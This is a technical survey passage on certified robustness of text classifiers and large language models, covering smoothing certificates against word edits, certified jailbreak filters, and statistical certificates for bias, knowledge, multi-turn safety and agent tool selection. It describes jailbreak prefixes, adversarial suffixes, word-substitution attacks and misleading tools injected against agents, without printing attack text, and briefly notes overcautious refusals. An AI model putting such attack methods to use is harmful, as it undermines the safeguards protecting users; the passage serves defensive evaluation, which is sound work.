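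*CERT-ED* itself makes copies by deleting each word with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, a method that *RS-Del* (2023) introduced for general sequences. Deletion works against insertions because a copy that has lost the inserted word is also a possible copy of the original. The same holds for a replaced word, and $r$ such words all disappear with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$. The vote shares can therefore move by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$, which takes the place of $q_X$. If $\mu_1$ is a lower limit on the winner's share and $\mu_2$ an upper limit on the runner-up's, the answer is safe from any $r$ insertions, deletions and replacements as long as

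$$p_{\text{del}}^{\,r} \ge 1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}.$$

Even when the vote is unanimous, the certificate covers $r$ edits only if $p_{\text{del}}^r$ is at least one half. This limits it to three edits at a deletion rate of 80%, six at 90% and 13 at 95%, however long the text is. The table gives the results for RoBERTa at the paper's selected deletion rates.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified edits |
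|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Signs of spam and unreliable news are spread throughout a text, so the vote stays nearly unanimous even with 90% of the words removed, and the median reaches the cap of six edits. Film reviews are about as long, but their labels depend more on a few words, and the IMDB median is two edits. That median isn't directly comparable with the 87.35% reported by Ye and colleagues, who let the attacker change every word but only to listed synonyms, so neither perturbation set contains the other.

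A long text can lose a larger share of its words and still be readable, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with length to keep about the same number of words on average. If that number is 23, a 230-word text loses 90% of its words and a 1,150-word text loses 98%, which raises the cap on replaced words from six to 34. The proof becomes harder because an attacker who adds a word now also changes the deletion rate for all the others. The method handles this by solving a small optimisation problem to find the worst way the votes could be spread over copies of different lengths.

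On four datasets, again with RoBERTa, the average number of certified edits rose by more than 50%, with accuracy at most about two points lower than with earlier smoothing methods. The paper also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which amounts to roughly five more edits. Each extra edit multiplies the count by more than a million, because an attacker can put any of about 50,000 vocabulary items in any of hundreds of places.

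Certifying more edits is not always better. Two edits can turn "a good film" into "not a good film" or "a bad film", and a classifier certified for two edits must give all three phrases the same label. *CERT-ED* acknowledges that a few edits can change the meaning, especially in sentiment analysis, and Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues call edit distance a syntactic surrogate for preserved meaning.

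### Large language models

None of these proofs depend on the model's size, so they also apply to a large language model that chooses between labels. *CluCERT* (2025) smooths language models by replacing some words with similar ones, and *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank texts. The 2023 work on self-denoising is an earlier example.

Open-ended answers are a problem for any vote because a model may reply to 5,000 altered prompts with 5,000 different paragraphs, leaving no majority to certify. A developer can instead certify a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2023 method that deletes tokens to protect such a filter against added text. If an attacker appends a string of symbols to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened copies can be the original prompt, which the filter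 may recognise. The method can give certificates against very long additions, but the certified accuracy depends on how well the filter does on the original prompts. The paper also mentions a 2023 defence that changes random characters, and notes that it gives no certificate for an individual input.

### What the certificate costs and what it leaves open

All these guarantees apply to the vote, so a developer who certifies smoothed BERT and then deploys BERT alone has no guarantee. The 20.1% accuracy under attack shows how much that can matter. Deploying the vote requires running the model many times for every text, even when nobody asks for a certificate. The table gives the number of model runs used for each certificate, including those that determine the predicted class.

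| How the copies differ | Pretrained model | Changes covered | Runs per text | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | BERT | All words, to listed synonyms | 5,000 | 99% |
| Hidden words | RoBERTa | Any replacement of up to $d$ words | 6,000 | 95% |
| Gaussian noise | BERT with a new encoder | All words, to listed synonyms | 30,050 | 99.9% |
| Deleted words (fixed rate) | RoBERTa | Up to $r$ edits of any kind | 5,000 | 95% |

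A developer can process the copies in parallel because they don't depend on each other, but the total work is still thousands of times that of an ordinary answer or an IBP check. Under the error formula of Ye and colleagues, halving the sampling error takes four times as many copies.

The confidence level applies to the random draw of the copies. At 99%, a text that deserves no certificate has at most a 1% chance of getting one through lucky draws. Among 1,250 such reviews, that would allow about a dozen false certificates, though the real number should be much lower because only borderline votes are at risk. The percentage doesn't measure how a model behaves over the prompts users send, which requires a different kind of certificate.

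The theorem guarantees that the winning class keeps the largest share of votes among all possible copies of the attacked text, but in practice the classifier can only count votes from a random sample of them. The winning class's lead may be tiny. If its true share is 50.5%, a vote over 1,000 random copies will often come out the other way. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* deals with this by letting the classifier abstain when the count is too close, but an attacker may still be able to force an abstention.

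Smoothing doesn't extend a certificate to other sentences either, so a certified review can still have a vulnerable neighbour one word away.

### Synonym lists that ignore context

Context still matters when choosing which substitutions a synonym-based method should certify. BERT gives "kind" different vectors in "a kind man" and "a kind of thriller", but the synonym list comes from static vectors and is the same for both. If the list contains "gentle", the certificate for the second phrase covers "a gentle of thriller", which is ungrammatical and of no use to an attacker, and it may leave out "a sort of thriller". In other sentences, a listed swap may read well but change the meaning, and the certificate then guarantees that the model's prediction stays the same when it should change.

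A developer could reduce this problem by applying the language-model filter of Jia and colleagues to the attacker's lists. The bound on the vote would remain valid, but the verifier would have to compute the smaller set to benefit from the filter.

The sampling lists can't easily depend on the whole sentence. The overlaps multiply because each word's list depends on that word alone. If a language model chose the random replacements to suit the sentence, changing one word would also change the lists at other positions, and the product would no longer bound the shift in the vote. Zeng and colleagues tried something similar on SST-2, letting a language model decide which words to hide. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 12.9% to 23.4%, but they report no certificates for that version.

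## Statistical certificates over a distribution of prompts

A statistical certificate is a confidence bound on how often a model behaves acceptably on prompts drawn at random from a stated distribution. The certificates in earlier sections start from one text or from a region around known texts, so they usually don't cover a new sentence. For a statistical certificate, the verifier tests a small sample of prompts, and the bound also applies to untested prompts from the same distribution. Because the bound is on a rate, it doesn't guarantee an acceptable answer to any particular prompt.

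### From a sample of prompts to a guaranteed rate

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, used this approach to look for counterfactual bias, a difference in meaning between a model's answers to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. Let $\Delta$ be a distribution over sets of such prompts, $L$ the model, and $D$ a bias detector that returns 0 when it finds no bias. The certificate bounds the probability

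$$C = \Pr_{(P_1,\dots,P_s)\sim\Delta}\bigl[D(L(P_1),\dots,L(P_s)) = 0\bigr].$$

The verifier draws $n$ sets independently, runs the model on them, and counts the $k$ sets that pass the detector. It then applies a formula that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The one-sided lower limit on the true rate is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} = \alpha.$$

The left side is the chance of at least $k$ passes if the true rate is $p$. When all 50 samples pass, this chance is $p^{50}$, so at 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$) the limit is $0.05^{1/50}$, or about 94.2%. A model with a lower true rate would pass all 50 less than 5% of the time. A single failure lowers the limit to 90.9%.

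This calculation does not depend on the model's size or inner workings, so it works for a commercial model that outsiders can only query. However, guaranteeing a high pass rate takes many samples, with 299 passes and no failures needed for 99%, and 2,995 for 99.9%.

The draws must also be independent. Suppose a script draws five prompts and repeats each ten times, and the model always answers a given prompt the same way. The 50 passes then contain no more information than five, and the correct limit is $0.05^{1/5}$, or 55%. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing prompt distributions, partly so that developers do not have to ensure independence by hand.

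### Bias under three kinds of prefix

In the bias experiments, models had to complete a sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman. The 250 sentences came from BOLD, a dataset for measuring bias. The sampler put the same random prefix in front of both prompts, so each certificate covers one sentence and a distribution of prefixes.

The simplest prefixes were strings of random tokens. A second distribution modified a well-known jailbreak (a text written to get around a model's safety training) by mixing in instructions from other jailbreaks and replacing some tokens at random. A third added random noise to the jailbreak's embeddings, which requires access to the model's embeddings.

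The table gives the percentage of unbiased answers. The first two columns come from ordinary tests with fixed prompts. The others give the lower and upper limits of the certificates, averaged over the 250 sentences.

| Model | No prefix | Original jailbreak | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks | Noisy embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 41.0 | 92–100 | 22–42 | 30–52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5 | 50.2 | 92–100 | 44–67 | – |
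| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2 | 74.1 | 92–100 | 60–83 | – |
| Vicuna-7B | 99.9 | 89.4 | 93–100 | 90–99 | 73–89 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 92–100 | 80–96 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6 | 99.8 | 93–100 | 92–100 | – |

Each certificate used 50 samples and split the 5% error between its two limits, so a perfect score gives a lower limit of $0.025^{1/50}$, or 92.9%. A cell with 93–100 therefore means that the model almost never failed, but it doesn't show whether the true success rate is 95% or 99.99%.

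GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.9% of the time after the original jailbreak but clearly did worse with the mixed versions, a drop that a fixed test would have missed. By contrast, on a second dataset, about racial stereotypes, the larger Vicuna model was unbiased only 76.2% of the time after the original jailbreak, while its average certificate for the mixed versions was 92–100%. The changes had apparently weakened the jailbreak. An attacker who knows the original would use that one, so a high rate over its variations gives no protection.

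### The judge's mistakes

The certificate bounds how often the detector finds no bias, and the detector can be wrong. For the BOLD experiments, its verdicts matched human judgement in 76% of cases. If it overlooks one biased answer in four and never flags an unbiased one, a certified rate of 94.2% guarantees only that 92.2% of answers are unbiased. If it overlooks half of the biased answers, the guarantee drops to 88.4%. Drawing more prompts reduces the sampling error but does not correct for the detector's mistakes.

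A refusal also counts as unbiased. Chaudhary and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude and Llama passed some of the tests because they refused to answer, so a high certified rate doesn't mean the model was helpful.

### Questions drawn from a knowledge graph

Answers to multiple-choice questions are easier to judge because a program can compare the chosen option with the correct one. In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) generated such questions from two knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. One graph covers precision medicine, and the other covers general knowledge from Wikipedia.

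The sampler picks a small chain or network of linked entities and turns it into a question, such as which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with another. The prompt includes a passage about each entity, so the model can find the answer in the text. In the harder version, the sampler shuffles the passages and adds distractors, which are passages about other entities that have the same kind of link and could lead the model to a wrong answer.

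Each certificate used 250 questions and has a confidence level of 95%. The table gives the limits on the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 50 distributions for general knowledge and nine for medicine.

| Model | General, plain | General, with distractors | Medicine, plain | Medicine, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89 | 64–75 | 97–100 | 92–98 |
| GPT-4o | 80–89 | 62–74 | 97–100 | 85–95 |
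| Phi-3 (14B) | 54–66 | 33–45 | 93–98 | 75–85 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 30–41 | 22–33 | 43–56 | 39–52 |

Distractors lowered the limits for every model. The ranges with and without distractors overlap for Gemini 1.5 Pro on medicine and for the small Llama model on both graphs, so the paper's claim that the upper limits with distractors are consistently below the lower limits without them is not quite true.

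Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87% on a fixed set of plain general-knowledge questions, within its certified range of 80–89%. The paper also argues that ordinary benchmarks inflate performance, but the large gap appears only with distractors, so most of it comes from testing harder prompts. A developer could add distractors to an ordinary benchmark and see much the same drop. The certificate adds an explicit description of the prompts and an error margin that holds for them.

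*Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) presents this research again as a conference paper, with the same two subject areas.

### Conversations, agents and private data

A guarantee for single answers weakens quickly over a conversation. If a model were guaranteed to have at least a 94.2% probability of staying safe at each turn, whatever had happened before, the guarantee would fall to $0.942^{10}$, or 55%, over ten turns and to 30% over twenty. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decay by grouping conversation states into clusters in embedding space, called modes. It uses separate bounds for staying safely in one mode and for moving safely to another, then bases the overall guarantee on the worst possible sequence of modes.

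A developer can avoid the multiplication by treating each whole conversation as one sample. Chaudhary and colleagues describe one such method, published by Wang and others in 2025. It links harmful questions with similar meanings in a graph, then follows a random path through the graph to choose the user's questions. The certificate bounds the share of conversations in which the model gives a harmful answer at any point. Fifty safe conversations, however long, would again guarantee that at least 94.2% are safe, but only among conversations generated this way.

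*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) applies the idea to agents, language models that choose software tools to carry out a task. A simulated attacker adds misleading tools over several rounds and adapts each one to the agent's last choice. Rounds within a trial depend on each other, but complete trials are independent, so the Clopper–Pearson formula still works.

That paper reports an upper limit on how often the agent chooses correctly. If the agent failed in all 50 trials, the limit would be 5.8%. An upper limit is more useful against real attackers than a lower one, because a cleverer attacker can do at least as well as a random one with the same options. A model's success rate against the best attack is therefore no higher than its rate against random attacks, but it could be zero even if the model usually survives random attacks.

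The privacy results in *Lumos* depend heavily on whether they cover one answer per prompt or every answer the model could generate. *Lumos* tests whether jailbreak prefixes can make two small models, Llama 3.2 (3B) and Qwen 3 (4B), reveal email addresses. With one answer per prompt under the models' default settings, the certified rate of keeping the address private was 94–99% for both. The second calculation used Beaver, a verifier that bounds the probability of a leak over all possible answers to a prompt, and averaged its bounds over 50 sampled prompts. This gave ranges of 39–90% for Llama and 52–76% for Qwen. The paper's headline figure, at least a 24% chance of a leak from Qwen, comes from the second calculation, whereas the certified chance under the default settings was between 1% and 6%.

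### When the prompts come from somewhere else

A statistical certificate no longer applies when the distribution of prompts changes. In *Lumos*, researchers showed simulated road scenes to two models that accept images and asked whether a right turn was possible. The road was always clear, so the correct answer was always yes. For Qwen2-VL, the certified rate of correct answers was 78–88% in clear weather but 3–10% in heavy rain, so the clear-weather certificate would have greatly overstated the model's accuracy in the rain.

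The shift to rain doesn't always lower the rate. When asked whether the car needed to stop, the other model, Llava, improved from 19–30% in clear weather to 58–71% in rain. The paper describes Qwen's wrong answers about the right turn as unsafe, but in its printed example, the model advises against turning because of poor visibility. That answer is overcautious, and might be sensible in real heavy rain, so this certificate, too, depends on how the judge grades answers.

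If the new distribution only changes how often the old prompts occur, the certificate still gives a bound on the failure rate. For example, if no prompt becomes more than three times as likely, the failure rate can at most triple, so a certified limit of 5.8% becomes 17.4%. This argument fails if users write prompts that the old distribution could not produce.

Kumar partly addresses such new inputs by limiting the average distance they move, the Wasserstein distance, to a chosen $\epsilon$, so some inputs may change a lot if most change little.

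A guarantee of this form follows if a model's chance of answering correctly falls by at most $\psi(d)$ when an input moves by a distance $d$, where $\psi$ is an increasing function that flattens out. Pair each old input with a new one that has the same correct answer, so that the average distance within pairs is at most $\epsilon$. Because $\psi$ flattens out, the average of $\psi(d)$ is no larger than $\psi$ of the average distance, and

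$$\text{new accuracy} \;\ge\; \text{old accuracy} - \psi(\epsilon).$$

For text, the random word deletion used for smoothing would supply a suitable $\psi$. With a deletion rate of 90%, $r$ edits change the chance of a correct answer on a random copy by at most $1 - 0.9^r$. If that chance averages 93% on the old texts, it is at least 83% on any new collection that differs by one edit per text on average, at least 52% with five edits, and at least about 5% with twenty. Such a guarantee would cover typing errors and small changes of wording, but not a new topic or kind of user.

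### Random and worst-case substitutions

A model can be highly robust to random changes in a set of texts but very vulnerable to adversarial changes in the same texts. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured both for BERT on IMDB reviews. They allowed changes to up to a quarter of the words in a review, with up to five possible substitutes for each word.

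A worst-case search found misclassified versions of 89.9% of 1,000 reviews that BERT had originally classified correctly. The search replaced an average of 4.5 words in reviews that average 215 words. BERT also classified 5,000 randomly drawn permitted versions of each review. This sample size puts the estimated share of correct classifications within 2.5 percentage points of the true share with 99.5% confidence. The estimate was above 90% for 90.66% of the reviews.

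If both percentages hold for the same set of reviews, at least 80% of them belong to both groups. BERT correctly handles nine out of ten random versions of such a review, but an attacker can find one that it gets wrong.

Suppose an attack works only if four particular words are each replaced by one particular substitute out of five. A random version of the prompt that changes a quarter of the words makes each of these replacements with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and all four with probability $0.05^4$, or about one in 160,000. A tester who tries 5,000 random versions would miss that combination about 97% of the time. An attacker can instead use the model's scores to build up the combination one word at a time.

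Yang and colleagues conclude that models like BERT are usually robust when nobody is trying to fool them. Their argument treats a writer's choice among synonyms as roughly random, with each synonym equally likely. Real writers don't choose words this way, so the 90% figure may not describe their texts exactly, but the argument is a reasonable explanation for why a model still works well in ordinary use when each review has so many harmful versions.

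They also obtained guarantees that cover every allowed change, by limiting the number of substituted words and testing every resulting version. BERT classified 87.3% of the sampled IMDB reviews correctly under any single substitution, 74.1% under any two and 61.5% under any three. These certificates are exact and apply to BERT itself, because they use neither bounds on embeddings nor voting. But checking three substitutions took nearly two hours per certified review. Short sentences were faster to check, but BERT was much less robust on them. On the sentence pairs of SNLI, only 28.6% of its answers held under all single-word substitutions.

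*Lumos* describes statistical certification as the strongest guarantee attainable for real-world deployments. That may be true at present for long, open-ended answers from a commercial model, but for a classifier, exhaustive checking and smoothing can each give a stronger guarantee about a single text. The choice of guarantee should depend on who writes the prompts. A failure rate over random prompts is useful to a developer who wants to know how often ordinary users will get a bad answer, but it offers little protection against someone who can try thousands of prompts and keep the one that causes a failure.

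### Certified robustness and security

Certificates that hold for every permitted change also have limits as a security measure. Cullen and colleagues argue in a position paper that researchers must solve several problems before such certificates are ready for meaningful use in practice.

The "paradox of detection without distinction" is that a missing certificate may mean either that an attacker has altered a text or that an unaltered text is close to the boundary between two classes. The certified network of Jia and colleagues classified 81% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly, and 74.2% were both correct and certified. A filter that rejected every review without a certificate would therefore reject about 8% of the unaltered reviews that the network had classified correctly, with no way to distinguish them from attacks.

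Cullen and colleagues also object that practitioners have no clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes. This seems plausible, since one certificate covers two edits of any kind, another covers unlimited swaps from a synonym list, and a third gives a lower bound of 93% over random jailbreaks. These certificates measure different things, so comparing their numbers doesn't show which is safer.

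Their remaining concern is that the word "guaranteed" can create security risks by leading users to expect more than the proof provides. Statistical certificates can be misread in the same way. The paper on knowledge comprehension gives bounds on the probability that a model correctly answers "any question drawn from the specification distribution". Here "any" means one question drawn at random, but a hurried reader could take it to mean "every".

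An earlier paper, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), instead defends certificates that cover a ball around an input. It argues that robustness inside the ball is a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and that a proof ends the cycle in which new attacks break each new defence. It also suggests that robust models may have other benefits, and that accuracy and certifiability may not fundamentally conflict.

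The two positions are largely compatible, since a model can meet a minimal requirement and still be insecure. A proof rules out successful attacks inside the perturbation set, but attackers can move outside it, as the vulnerable neighbours of certified sentences show. The suggestion about accuracy remains open for text. Certified training lowered the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' network on unaltered reviews by eight points, but that doesn't prove a better method would lower it as much.

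A minimal robustness requirement is also harder to apply to language than to images, because a small ball around a word's vector often contains no other word. A language model could be robust throughout that ball without being robust to even one synonym substitution.
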